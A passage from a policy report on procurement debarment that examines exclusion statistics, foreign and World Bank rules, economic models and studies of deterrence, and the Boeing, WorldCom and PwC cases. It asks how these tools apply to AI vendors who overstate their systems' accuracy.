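| Proposed debarment | No | 1,165 |
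| Debarment | No | 1,009 |
| Voluntary exclusion | No | 15 |
| Administrative agreement | Yes | 47 |

These figures count actions rather than companies, so a firm that an agency suspends, proposes to debar and then debars appears three times. They also include actions against individuals and recipients of grants and loans. Homeland Security imposed 315 of the 1,009 debarments. GSA, which wrote the contract clause for language models, imposed 16.

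Bradley's *Suspension and Debarment Annual Report Key Takeaways* (2021) reports 3,358 suspensions, proposed debarments and debarments in fiscal year 2019. By 2023 the total had fallen to 2,597. More recent figures cover only selected agencies and count each excluded party once. By that measure, exclusions fell from 415 in fiscal year 2024 to 258 in 2025, the lowest number in ten years of Robbins's annual study. Far more of these exclusions involved small firms than large ones.

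Some much larger suspension figures in the news mostly count people and firms that are not government contractors. For example, *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over suspected pandemic fraud by July 2026.

Debarring officials received 2,018 referrals in 2023 and turned down only 56. If they treat AI cases the same way, the main obstacle to exclusion probably comes before referral. A contracting officer who gets a refund for a bad report may consider the matter closed and never refer it.

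### Settlements in place of exclusion

A supplier can avoid debarment by signing an administrative agreement, which the agency publishes. The supplier typically promises to strengthen its ethics and controls, and may have to remove the people responsible or pay an independent monitor. In a voluntary exclusion, the supplier instead agrees to stay out of federal work for a period.

An agreement with an AI vendor could require an outside tester to confirm every accuracy figure before the vendor uses it in a bid. This might protect buyers better than a three-year ban, because a vendor can return with the same sales practices when the ban ends. But the agency would need someone who could judge the tests, and a general corporate ethics monitor might not have the skills.

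### The UK, the EU and the World Bank

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets a minister put a supplier on a central debarment list. Public buyers must reject a firm listed on a mandatory ground, such as a fraud conviction, and may reject one listed on a discretionary ground. The discretionary grounds include gaining an unfair advantage by giving a buyer misleading information. They also include a serious breach of contract, which can include a breach that ends in a settlement. A refund like Deloitte's might therefore be enough to open a case in Britain, but in the United States it would be only one piece of evidence.

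The list appears to have stayed empty throughout 2025. The first investigations concerned seven companies that a public inquiry had criticised over the Grenfell Tower fire. The government later paused these investigations to avoid harming the criminal one.

EU Directive 2014/24 leaves most exclusion decisions to the public body running each tender. That body can exclude a bidder for serious misrepresentation about its qualifications, or for negligently giving misleading information that could influence the award. The second ground is well suited to false claims about AI because the buyer does not have to show that the bidder lied. In Esaprojekt (2017), a case about hospital software in Poland, the EU's Court of Justice held that sufficiently serious negligence could count as misrepresentation even under the earlier directive.

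A bidder in the EU has a right to show that it has reformed, a process known as self-cleaning. It must pay or promise compensation, help the authorities establish the facts and take concrete steps to prevent a repeat. If the evidence is sufficient, the buyer cannot exclude it. British law has a similar test, but US officials have more discretion.

| System | Who decides | Is carelessness enough for a misleading claim? | Usual length |
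|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An agency official | Possibly, under the general ground | Up to three years |
| UK | The buyer, or a minister for the central list | Yes, if the supplier gained an unfair advantage | Up to five years |
| EU directive | The buyer, under national law | Yes, negligence can be enough | Up to three years from the event |
| World Bank | A Bank official, with appeal to a sanctions board | Recklessness is enough | Three years as a starting point |

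The World Bank has the most experience of punishing false claims about a supplier's ability. Its definition of fraud covers any misrepresentation that "knowingly or recklessly" misleads someone for gain. The Bank has sanctioned roughly a thousand firms and people since 1999, including a few dozen a year recently. Most of its cases involve fraud, typically forged certificates of past work, invented staff qualifications and false financial guarantees.

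The World Bank usually starts from a three-year debarment, after which the firm must satisfy the Bank that it has a working compliance programme. Debarments agreed in settlements can be much shorter. In 2019 the Bank debarred China Railway Construction Corporation, a state-owned builder, and two subsidiaries for nine months, after they misrepresented whose staff, equipment and experience supported a bid for a road project in Georgia. The companies then had to meet the Bank's conditions for another two years. Four other development banks generally enforce World Bank debarments only if they last more than a year, so the companies also avoided a wider ban.

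Most of these false claims are much easier to check than an AI system's accuracy. An investigator can ask a supposed former client whether a road was built. The same method would expose an AI startup that invented customers, as prosecutors say AllHere's founder did in claims to investors. It would not reveal that a fraud detector catches 60% of fraudulent claims rather than the 95% its supplier promised.

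### Exclusions involving AI

The closest known case comes from Poland. In 2025 a road maintenance company reportedly lost its place in a tender after it defended its low price with tax rulings that an AI tool had invented. The national procurement appeals chamber found that the company had misled the buyer. The company was excluded for unverified AI use, but only from that tender, so it could still bid elsewhere.

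Miami-Dade's school district debarred an AI vendor, AllHere, for three years, but the reason was that AllHere had abandoned its contract. GAO dismissed Oready's protests because they cited invented decisions, but it did not bar the company from contracts. In late November 2026, Federal News Network discussed allegations that a defence company had exaggerated its AI's ability to predict world events. Those allegations are not known to have led to an exclusion.

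There may be other cases that no one has connected to AI. An exclusion record gives the legal cause, so a contractor that delivered unchecked AI output for years could be listed only for a history of poor performance.

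## What models and studies say about debarment as a deterrent

Governments have excluded too few suppliers over AI to measure whether the threat of debarment deters others. Economists have mostly studied that threat as a deterrent to bribery and to collusion, where rival bidders secretly agree who will win and at what price. The evidence is thin even for these offences. A 2013 United Nations guidebook called debarment a proven weapon against corruption, but Auriol and Søreide point out that it cited no research, and they found none that supported the claim.

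### Why a ban deters some firms and not others

Auriol and Søreide built a model to work out when debarment should deter bribery. A government repeatedly buys the same kind of product, which several firms can supply. Each time, an official either holds an auction, which takes time and money, or awards the contract directly to one firm at a high price. When an auction would be worthwhile, a firm can bribe the official to hide this and award it the contract directly. If the government discovers the bribe, it bars the firm permanently.

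Suppose a contract costs a firm anywhere from nothing to $1 million to carry out, and the government pays $1 million if it awards the contract without an auction. A firm that gets the contract this way makes $500,000 on average, before subtracting the bribe. In an honest auction between two firms, each makes about $167,000 on average, counting the times it loses. With ten firms, the average is only about $9,000, because each firm seldom wins and earns little when it does. An honest firm in a crowded market therefore has little future profit to protect, while a successful bribe is still worth almost $500,000.

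Rearranged, the model's main condition is that debarment makes even the smallest bribe unprofitable if

i ≤ p × [2c + (N + 1)w] / [N(N + 1) − 2]

Here i is the firm's discount rate, the return it would demand for waiting one round for its profit, and it is high for an impatient firm. As before, p is the chance of detection. N is the number of firms, and c is the share of rounds in which an auction is worth holding and a firm therefore has a contract to bribe for. Finally, w measures the other government business a ban would take away, relative to a contract worth bribing for.

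The table shows the highest discount rate at which the threat works, if there is one round a year, c is 0.5 and w is 0.4:

| Competing firms | Expected profit per firm in an honest auction | Highest discount rate, 10% detection | Highest discount rate, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $167,000 | 5.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | $83,000 | 2.6% | 13% |
| 5 | $33,000 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 10 | $9,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

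If the government caught half of all bribes, a firm with a discount rate of 10% would stay honest in a market of two or three firms but pay the bribe in a market of five. If the government caught only one bribe in ten, the firm would pay in all four markets. These results assume a permanent ban, and a three-year ban would deter less.

A ban deters more when it covers many other agencies. If that coverage raises w from 0.4 to 2, the limit for five firms at 50% detection rises from 6.1% to 23%.

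The model also assumes that the government debars every firm it catches. But the OECD counted two debarments among 427 foreign bribery cases in its 2014 report. If a government debars only half of the firms it catches, p in the formula halves.

When the threat of a ban is too weak to deter bribery, bans can make matters worse for years before they help. Each ban removes a bidder, and bribery stops only once the market is small enough for honesty to be more profitable. With a 5% discount rate and a 50% chance of detection, a market of ten firms would have to shrink to five. That would take 20 years on average, because the government would catch a firm in a quarter of the rounds. If new firms kept replacing the banned ones, the market would never shrink and the bribery would continue.

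### Wrongful bans and shared blacklists

A wide ban also does more harm when the buyer is wrong about the supplier. *Should I Share or Should I not?* (Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2025) models whether agencies should share their blacklists. In the model, a large firm bids for the contracts of two public buyers, against a different small local firm each time. The contracts cannot specify everything the buyers care about, such as how helpful a support team is, but each buyer can judge the work afterwards and permanently ban a firm that did it badly. If the buyers share a blacklist, a firm that one of them bans loses both markets.

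In the model, sharing does not deter more cheating when the buyers never misjudge the work. It doubles the punishment, because a firm that cheats one buyer loses both markets, but the firm can double its gain too by cheating both buyers at once.

This seems to contradict Auriol and Søreide, in whose model wider bans are more effective. The results differ because a wide ban in their model also takes away contracts on which the firm has no opportunity to cheat. Both situations occur with AI contractors. A vendor that sells one product to 20 agencies can make the same false accuracy claim to all of them, so a shared ban may add little. A consultancy that also does honest audit work for those agencies has more to lose from a wide ban than it could gain from one unchecked report.

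In the model of Albano and colleagues, sharing a debarment list weakens deterrence when one buyer sometimes mistakes good work for bad. Suppose good work earns a firm 80% less profit than cutting corners. With separate lists, a firm with a discount rate of 25% or less does good work for a buyer that never errs. If that buyer shares a list with one that misjudges a fifth of all good work, the limit falls to about 19%. A firm with a discount rate of 20% would then start cutting corners for the accurate buyer too.

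The firm takes more of its profit now because honesty protects its future business less reliably. In the model, it wins a quarter of the auctions, so the error-prone buyer wrongly bans it in 5% of rounds. After ten rounds, there is a 40% chance that a firm whose work was always good has lost both customers.

Albano and colleagues wanted to study the costs of sharing debarment lists, so they left out most of the benefits. Their model therefore does not show that separate lists are better overall. Even if a shared list deters nobody, it protects the second buyer from a firm that has already cheated the first.

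The United States uses the shared version, in which one agency's exclusion normally covers the whole executive branch. In the earlier example of a 400-case AI accuracy test, an honest vendor had a 3% chance of failing through bad luck. If ten agencies each ran such a test, the vendor would have a 26% chance of failing at least one. Imposing a government-wide ban after any failed test would therefore exclude many honest vendors. Agencies could avoid most of that risk by sharing the test cases and scores, so that a second agency can check the result before anyone proposes a ban.

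### Short bans in a laboratory auction

Removing a bidder may also help the remaining firms collude, because a smaller group can coordinate more easily. Auriol and Søreide say that a government that bans a whole cartel may have nobody left to buy from. In their model, banning only the firm that won the rigged contract would deter collusion as well as banning the whole cartel. They also warn that debarment can discourage confessions. Competition authorities often waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess, but they usually cannot protect that firm from a procurement ban.

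Cartels are secret, so researchers cannot easily count how many a ban prevents. *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, 2021) instead used auctions in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Participants bid in groups of four for imaginary contracts and earned real money. Each group had two "strong" bidders, with costs between 20 and 60 points, and two "weak" bidders, with costs between 80 and 120. The lowest bid won, and no bid could exceed 140.

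Before each auction, the strong bidders could agree to collude. If they did, one paid the other to stand aside and could then bid far above its own cost, because it had only the weak bidders to beat. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the organisers discovered half of these agreements and punished them with a three-round ban, a six-round ban, or a fine of 24 points, set to match the cost of a three-round ban. Twelve groups played 16 rounds of each version.

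| Penalty | How often strong bidders chose to collude | Rounds with strong bidders banned | Average winning bid | Efficiency (100% if the cheapest firm always wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% | 70.7 | 88% |
| Three-round ban | 58% | 27% | 65.0 | 72% |
| Six-round ban | 23% | 7% | 43.7 | 87% |
| Fine | 48% | 0% | 50.9 | 92% |

The long ban cut collusion by three-quarters, and the buyer paid 38% less than with no penalty. The organisers rarely had to impose the ban because it deterred so much collusion.

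The short ban also reduced collusion, but it saved the buyer little, and the price difference from the version with no penalty could be due to chance. The strong bidders were absent from more than a quarter of the auctions, leaving only expensive firms to bid. Assuming the winning bid in those auctions averaged about 100 points, it averaged about 52 in the rest, roughly the same as under the fine. Higher prices during the bans therefore seem to have offset most of the buyer's savings from deterrence.

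Cerrone and colleagues also suspect that weak bidders learned to keep their prices up without an explicit agreement under the short ban, because they had more time alone together. When the strong bidders were absent, weak bidders asked for 106 points on average under the short ban and 92 under the long one.

The evidence for this is weak. The long ban removed the strong bidders from only 13 of 192 auctions, so the average of 92 comes from 26 bids. Bids of 106 are also compatible with honest competition. Under the study's formula, two weak bidders competing honestly would ask for 110 points on average, because each can safely add a margin once its lower-cost rivals are gone.

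The experiment is the most direct evidence that the threat of a ban can change behaviour, but its participants knew that collusion had a 50% chance of being detected. If that chance were 10%, a six-round ban would exclude a colluding bidder from 0.6 rounds on average. That is less than the 1.5-round average for the short ban at 50%, which left collusion above half.

The effect of a ban's length also depends on how often the firm bids. Three years is a long exclusion for a vendor that competes for small contracts every month, but a company whose main customer buys a new system every five years may not lose any sales.

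### How much debarment hurts

Brazil provides the best evidence of what happens to real firms after debarment. A law that took effect in January 2014 required every public body to record its bans in a single public register. *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement* (Szerman, 2022) matches each workplace that entered the register between 2014 and 2016 with similar workplaces that had not been debarred, and compares how they changed before and after the ban.

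Debarment reduced the number of employees by 47.7% on average and raised by 15.1 percentage points the chance that a workplace would close or otherwise disappear from the formal economy. Szerman also tracked the workers and found that their annual earnings in formal jobs fell by about 22%, with losses still visible three years later. Workers who stayed employed throughout lost almost no earnings, so most of the loss came from unemployment.

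The loss of public contracts was probably the main cause. Debarred firms bid for and won fewer federal contracts, and the effects were larger for firms that depended more on government. Many of the firms paid no fine, and the legal maximum was too low to explain losses of this size. To isolate the effect of bad publicity, Szerman looked at people who had left the firms before the ban. Their earnings fell by 12.2%, though that estimate is less precise. She concludes that reputation played only a secondary role.

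These figures measure harm to debarred firms and their workers, not how much misconduct debarment prevents. Suppose debarment halves a firm's workforce. If the threat deters nobody, 100 suppliers might cheat and the government might catch and debar ten. If the threat works well, 20 might cheat and the government might catch and debar two. A study of the debarred firms would find the same 50% loss of jobs in both cases, even though the threat prevented 80 frauds in the second.

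All the firms in Szerman's sample had been accused of misconduct that the threat of a ban failed to prevent. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to find out whether firms that stayed off the register cheated less once the law was in force. That requires a measure of misconduct that does not depend on how hard the authorities look for it. The Medicare study of whistleblower suits used spending on the disputed treatments, but no equivalent exists for AI overclaims.

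Szerman's results are evidence about v in the deterrence condition p(r + d + v) ≥ g, where v is the future business that a firm loses. They suggest that v can be very large for a firm that depends on public contracts. They give no information about p, so they cannot show whether the left-hand side is at least as large as g, the gain from cheating.

The harm to employees might even reduce p. An engineer who knows that a vendor's accuracy figure is false may hesitate to report it if a ban would put colleagues out of work, since a whistleblower reward compensates only the engineer. This effect is speculative, but it would be strongest in small companies where the government is the main customer.

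### Exposed firms that grew

*Revealing Corruption* (Colonnelli, Lagaras and colleagues, 2022), another Brazilian study, seems to contradict Szerman's. Between 2003 and 2014, the federal government chose towns by televised lottery and sent auditors to inspect how they had spent federal money. The auditors published the names of firms involved in irregular contracts. The study compared 1,306 of these firms with similar ones that also sold to local governments. Over the next three years, the exposed firms' workforces grew 4.8% more than the other firms', even though the exposed firms won fewer public contracts.

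One likely reason is that most of the exposed firms could still bid, since an entry in an audit report was not a legal ban. Some towns avoided them, but the firms had time to find other customers. They borrowed and invested more, apparently to compete for private business. The firms Szerman studied lost access to every public buyer in the country as soon as their ban began.

The auditors also named many firms that had done little wrong. Colonnelli and colleagues used the audit reports to sort the firms by what they had done. Firms that had lost out because of rigged bidding grew after the audit, as did firms that had taken part in an irregular deal but delivered decent work. Firms that had taken the money and delivered badly or not at all shrank considerably. This last group most resembles Szerman's debarred firms, and the two studies' findings on such firms are consistent.

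Publicity alone can't explain the gap, because both groups suffered it and one of them grew. Brazil's deep recession for much of 2014 to 2016 may have contributed, because a firm that lost its public contracts then would have struggled to replace them. Both studies use comparison firms, which controls for the recession's general effect but not for this added difficulty.

Some of Szerman's firms may also have been failing before the ban. A company that is running out of money may stop delivering and be debarred for it. AllHere, the chatbot company that Miami-Dade's school district debarred, had furloughed its entire staff five months before the board approved the ban. Comparing its workforce with a healthy rival's would show a large decline that the ban did not cause. Szerman's matching reduces this problem but probably can't remove it. The problem is smaller in Colonnelli and colleagues'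 study because a lottery decided when the auditors came.

Most of the contrast is probably due to the difference between a ban and exposure alone, and to the different kinds of firm involved. The results suggest that publishing an AI vendor's poor test scores would do limited damage if the vendor has plenty of private customers. Publishing them could help honest competitors that had lost contracts to an exaggerated claim, much as firms harmed by rigged bidding in Brazil grew after the audits.

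### Scoring suppliers on past performance

A buyer can make future contracts depend on past conduct without banning anyone. Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water in and around Rome, tried this after several fatal accidents on its electrical works. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) describes how Acea drew up a list of 136 items, 51 about safety and 85 about quality, that an inspector could mark as compliant or not. From October 2007, its engineers visited randomly chosen work sites and recorded the results on tablets. Acea told its contractors at first that it was only modernising its inspections.

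Two months later, Acea told them the real purpose, which was to turn each contractor's results into an index between 0 and 1 and use it to award contracts. The index would count for 25% of a bid's score and the price for 75%. A contractor with an index of 0.9 could therefore beat one with an index of 0.5 even if its price was higher by up to 13% of the maximum Acea was willing to pay. Newcomers received the average index of the other bidders, so the scheme did not shut them out.

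Average compliance rose from 25% before the announcement to more than 80% before the first scored auction in May 2010, and later settled at about 90%. The improvement was broad:

| Type of item | Before the announcement | After the announcement, before scored auctions | During scored auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
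| Personnel | 32% | 67% | 91% | 96% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Underground works | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |

Nearly all the active contractors improved, but they improved most on the items that carried the most weight in the index, so they may have just learned to please the inspectors. However, Acea's customers also had fewer and shorter power cuts than those of other Italian utilities. Its water service, which the scheme didn't cover, showed no such improvement.

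A later version of the study, also titled *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023), found that Acea paid virtually nothing extra for better work, which would normally cost more. Prices fell at first, perhaps because a contractor had to win work before it could earn a good score, and rose again once most contractors had one. The paper values the benefits of safer sites at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, and those of fewer power cuts at another €6.6 million.

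Acea nevertheless dropped the scoring after about a year and 36 auctions. The earlier version of the study attributes this to doubts about whether EU law allowed a buyer to score the bidder as well as the bid. The later version emphasises strong opposition from bidders, whose profits had shrunk. Acea kept the inspections and gave its inspectors the power to halt a job when they found major violations, and compliance remained high.

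It is hard to tell which part of the scheme caused the improvement. Inspections alone achieved little in the first two months, when contractors had no reason to think the results mattered. Most of the improvement came after the announcement but before any auction used the scores, so the prospect of losing future contracts seems to have been enough to produce it. But the gains lasted after Acea replaced that prospect with the power to halt a job, which suggests that a credible immediate penalty can also sustain them.

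The United States has had much less success with a similar idea. Federal agencies have considered past performance when awarding contracts since the 1990s. Twenty years later, one of the people who created the policy wrote for Brookings, a research institute in Washington, that its impact had been disappointing. Contracting officers commonly complained that competing bidders' ratings seldom differed enough to affect a decision. The writer thought it had been a mistake to let contractors appeal ratings to a more senior official.

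Acea's inspectors had an easier task than American officials who judge a contractor's overall performance, because the inspectors answered 136 narrow yes-or-no questions. The American officials can avoid arguments by giving everyone good ratings. Removing the right to a review would make ratings harsher, but it would also leave more mistakes uncorrected, which weakens the incentive to do good work. Narrower questions would reduce both lenient ratings and mistakes.

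### From bribes to exaggerated AI claims

None of these studies examined false claims about a product, so their findings apply only partly to AI claims. The main difference is that a buyer can test an AI system but cannot test whether two bidders met in secret. In every model above, the weak point of debarment is the difficulty of detecting misconduct, and for many AI claims the buyer can improve detection at low cost. If the contract also ties payment to an acceptance test, the threat of debarment adds little deterrence.

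Debarment is more useful for claims that a buyer can't easily test. A vendor may invent safety tests, lie about who its customers are, or promise that a detector catches fraud nobody else would notice. Like bribery, these lies usually come to light by luck or through an insider, so the detection rate may be low. If it is, the first table suggests that a ban would deter only patient firms with few competitors.

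Many AI vendors have less to lose from debarment. Dozens of companies can build a chatbot on somebody else's AI model, and competition may leave each of them with a thin profit on honest work. A start-up that will run out of money without the next contract has an extremely high discount rate, because it has no future business to protect unless it wins. In the debarment model, a permanent ban failed as a deterrent when the discount rate was above 27.5%, even with only two firms and 50% detection. Such a vendor is more likely to respond to a contract that withholds payment until the system passes.

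The models fit careless errors worst, because they describe bribery, which is deliberate. A consultancy that delivers invented references is more like Acea's contractors, who had neglected paperwork and site safety while nobody enforced the rules. They improved once they knew exactly what the inspectors would check and that the results would affect future work. A buyer of reports could likewise announce that it will look up 20 randomly chosen references in every report and count the results in the next competition.

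A buyer of AI systems could score vendors on whether their earlier claims held up. A claim of 95% accuracy would count as sound if the system scored 94% on a large test, but not if it scored 80%. Under Acea's formula, a vendor with nine sound claims out of ten could outbid one with five out of ten even if its price were higher by up to 13% of the buyer's maximum price. Vendors would have a reason to promise only what they could deliver, and the buyer would not have to prove that anyone lied.

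Mistakes also do less harm under a score like this than under a ban. One unlucky test would lower a vendor's index by a tenth, which is worth about 3% of the maximum price, and the vendor could regain it. A small firm might lose half its workforce after a wrongful debarment.

But Andreyanov and colleagues warn that such a system suits only buyers that award many similar contracts. An agency that buys one fraud detector every six years would never collect ten results for the same vendor. It would have to borrow scores from other agencies, and a detector's accuracy on tax claims may be a poor guide to its accuracy on housing benefit claims.

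## Excluding a supplier the government depends on

In Auriol and Søreide's model, the threat of debarment works best when only two or three firms compete. Those are also the markets where losing a supplier harms a government most. Such markets are common. In a study of aid-funded infrastructure that Auriol and Søreide cite, most auctions for water and electricity works drew only two or three firms.

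Even so, governments have shut some very large suppliers out of new work for months at a time. Three cases from outside AI are well documented:

| | Boeing's rocket units | WorldCom | PwC Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Suspension | Proposed debarment | Agreement not to bid |
| Dates | 24 July 2003 to 4 March 2005 | 31 July 2003 to 7 January 2004 | April 2024 to 14 July 2025 |
| Length | Just over 19 months | Just over five months | About 15 months |
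| What the government still bought | One new launch, plus 12 already on order | Telephone and data services | An audit and licensed tax software |

### Boeing's rockets

In a 1998 competition for 26 satellite launches, the US Air Force awarded 19 to Boeing and seven to Lockheed Martin. An Air Force inquiry later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition.

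The U.S. Air Force (2003) responded by suspending three Boeing units that built and sold rockets, along with three former employees. The rest of Boeing could still bid for government work. The Air Force also moved seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed and disqualified Boeing from three more.

Less than ten weeks later the Air Force needed an exception. It had to launch a spy satellite from Vandenberg in California, and only Boeing could do the job, according to U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (2003). Lockheed had only just received permission to upgrade a launch site there. In December the Air Force again had only one seller to negotiate with, this time for a launch from Florida. Lockheed got that contract without competition because Boeing was ineligible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003).

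To end the suspension, Boeing accepted a retired general as an outside compliance officer and repaid the $1.9 million the review had cost the Air Force. It also agreed not to bill the Air Force for its legal costs, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. The Air Force credited Boeing with far-reaching changes to its processes and culture but gave few details. It could suspend the units again if a court convicted Boeing or new evidence emerged.

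The Air Force was also about to hold a competition for another 18 to 24 launches. Its acting secretary, Peter Teets, said it was "imperative that we have two proven launch systems" (FlightGlobal, *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*).

NBC News' *Air Force to lift Boeing launch ban* put Boeing's lost rocket business at $1 billion. In 2006 the company also agreed to pay $615 million to settle federal allegations about Lockheed's documents and a separate hiring scandal. But it kept 12 of the 19 launches it had won while holding those documents.

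### WorldCom's telephone lines

On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, also known as MCI, admitted overstating its earnings by nearly $4 billion. GSA took 13 months to propose debarring it. According to GAO's *GSA Actions Leading to Proposed Debarment of WorldCom* (2004), GSA's lawyers followed the case mainly through public sources. They recommended suspending two former executives but thought they had too little evidence against the company.

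GSA's inspector general then began a separate review and in June 2003 recommended excluding WorldCom. The debarring official met the company's managers and auditors and learned that the auditors had found ten serious weaknesses in its accounting controls. He proposed debarment on 31 July, which immediately barred WorldCom from new federal contracts.

By then the Defense Department, the Social Security Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration all relied on WorldCom. Witte (2003), in *Federal Ban Doesn't Hurt WorldCom Much*, counted at least seven contracts on which agencies had waived the ban by late October, five of them by Defense's communications agency. Converge Digest's summary of the same article, *Washington Post* (2003), puts the work at more than $100 million in under three months.

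WorldCom's government contracts brought in $500 million in 2002, according to *MCI/WorldCom Barred from New Government Contracts*, a notice from CWA, a trade union critical of the company. At that rate, the company would have earned about $115 million over the same number of days. The comparison is rough because some of the waived work may have been for later months, but agencies clearly kept buying.

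Leaving WorldCom would have been possible but expensive. One of its contracts was worth $396.5 million in fiscal year 2003, and switching suppliers would have cost $100 million to $200 million, or about a quarter to half of that amount, according to eWeek's *GSA to Closely Eye WorldCom*. Time was a bigger obstacle. Some services ran on WorldCom's own network, and analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *WorldCom Ban Seen as a Boost for Its Rivals* doubted that rivals would replace it unless the ban lasted as long as three years. Rivals would have had little reason to build a network for customers who might return to WorldCom in five months.

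WorldCom did change a great deal. GSA's *Administrative Agreement* (2004) records a new chief executive, an entirely new board, a reorganised ethics office and the departure of more than 40 employees who had known of the fraud or should have. The company also agreed to pay $500 million in cash and $250 million in stock to settle a lawsuit by the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The exclusion itself probably cost it much less.

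GSA dropped the proposed debarment of WorldCom on 7 January 2004 in return for regular reports until January 2007, according to Route Fifty's *GSA clears WorldCom for government competition* (2004). WorldCom's main federal contract was due to expire three days after that decision, and GSA promptly extended it.

### PwC's consultants

In January 2023 an Australian regulator announced that Peter Collins, a former head of international tax at the accounting firm PwC, had shared confidential information from government tax consultations with colleagues. At the time, PwC held 188 federal contracts worth A$506.7 million, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). Emails published in May showed that many more people at the firm were involved. The department told PwC to take them off all work under its main consulting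 panel, and PwC agreed.

In November 2023 PwC sold its entire state and federal government consulting business to an investment firm, which renamed it Scyne Advisory. The business had annual revenue of A$690 million and sold for A$1, according to NBR's *Ban on PwC Australia government work could be lifted*. PwC also promised not to compete for most government work until November 2028. The government moved its contracts to Scyne, which let it stop using PwC without losing the advisers.

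PwC did not formally agree to stop bidding for federal work until April 2024, five months after the sale. The Department of Finance insists that this pause "was not a ban" and was not meant as a punishment. The pause also stopped little, because PwC had already sold most of the business affected. The remainder was mainly auditing, and tax software that agencies used every day.

During the pause, PwC appointed four independent board members, including the chair. It had already replaced its chief executive, and it gave itself the power to take back profits from partners who misbehave. In August 2025, the finance department told agencies to treat PwC like any other supplier, with monitoring until June 2027. The Guardian's *Labor decision to lift ban on PwC ‘an insult’ to inquiry* (2025) reports that the department rejected a plea from three senators to keep the block in place.

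PwC has barely returned to government work. By January 2026 it had not won a competitive federal tender since the review, according to the Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026). It had three active contracts worth A$11.5 million in total, nearly all of it for an audit of the state-owned broadband company.

If the business that PwC sold had a 10% profit margin, the firm gave up about A$69 million a year, or A$345 million over the five years of the non-compete agreement. Almost all of that loss came from the sale rather than the pause.

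The finance department extended a similar pause on KPMG, over the firm's use of client information, from 30 September to 31 October 2026, according to the department's *Update on Procurement of Goods and Services from KPMG* (2026). Agencies could still use options to extend their existing KPMG contracts, which a US debarment normally prevents.

KPMG may have lost more business from private clients because of the scandal. Reuters reported that the property company Lendlease was dropping KPMG as its auditor. *KPMG Australia cuts 387 jobs as scandal collapses consulting revenue* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the firm made the cuts in August, after its consulting revenue had been falling for three years. The pause therefore cannot be the only cause of the cuts.

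### The "too big to debar" argument

Critics of these arrangements say some suppliers are too big to debar. An agency that cannot replace a firm will waive the ban or settle, and the firm knows this before it decides whether to cheat. Small suppliers lack this protection, and Auriol and Søreide warn that rules applied only to replaceable firms "condone illegal practices by the strong and powerful".

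Danielle Brian, who ran the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made a similar complaint about WorldCom in *GSA's Deal with WorldCom*. She said agencies rarely suspended major companies and typically lifted those suspensions just in time for a large contract. Boeing's suspension, which ended a year later, also fits her description.

Investors seem to have shared this view. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999) found in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* that news of a fraud investigation hurt the share prices of the 100 largest US defence contractors much less than those of smaller ones.

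The OECD's count of two debarments in 427 foreign bribery cases shows that debarment is very rare after foreign bribery. It does not show that large firms escape more often than small ones, though people often cite it as further proof of that. When a firm has served an agency well, the agency may also see little reason to ban it for a bribe paid on another continent.

Courts can share this reluctance, as a Norwegian case that Auriol and Søreide describe shows. A lower court found the engineering firm Norconsult guilty of bribery in Tanzania. On appeal, the judges considered that a conviction would expose the firm to debarment in Norway, on top of a World Bank ban. They found the company not criminally liable, partly because they thought the combined consequences unreasonable.

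Defenders of the system reply that large firms settle and reform because they fear debarment, so governments seldom have to impose it. Some evidence supports this. Auriol and Søreide note that US prosecutors mention debarment to hurry companies into settlements. In the Bonn laboratory auctions, too, the organisers seldom needed the six-round ban. One therefore cannot tell from a low number of debarments whether the threat works very well or nobody believes it.

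The three cases are more informative than the count, because they show when each firm changed and who was pressing it to.

The WorldCom case only modestly supports the reply. When GSA proposed debarment, the SEC had already sued the company, a bankruptcy court was supervising it and a court-appointed monitor was in place. WorldCom would have replaced its leaders and rebuilt its accounts without GSA. But GSA's notice also listed seven problems, including the staffing and reporting lines of the ethics office, and WorldCom dealt with them within five months. The contract's expiry date, which Brian saw as a reason for GSA to give in, may also have pushed WorldCom to act, because the company stood to lose its largest piece of government business if it was still ineligible on 10 January.

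Boeing's case is harder to reconcile with the critics' view that such firms are untouchable. The Air Force excluded Boeing's rocket units for longer than any major defence contractor had been excluded before, and it took ten launches away from the company. It could do this because Lockheed was able to do most of the work. Where Lockheed could not, the Air Force still gave Boeing the contract.

PwC reacted most strongly of the three. It gave up a business with A$690 million in revenue before the government had formally barred it from bidding, which suggests that a large firm can take the loss of public trust very seriously. It was also the easiest to replace, because consultants can keep advising the same department under a new name.

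The evidence partly supports both the critics and the defenders. Large suppliers can lose a great deal, but they lose it where someone else can do the work. These three cases may also make governments look tougher than they are, because firms that officials never dared to challenge would not be among them.

### Narrower bans and second suppliers

Governments can reduce the damage to themselves by excluding only part of a company. The Air Force was able to suspend three of Boeing's rocket units because the company's other military work did not depend on them. A partial exclusion would not have worked with WorldCom because the fraud was in the whole company's accounts.

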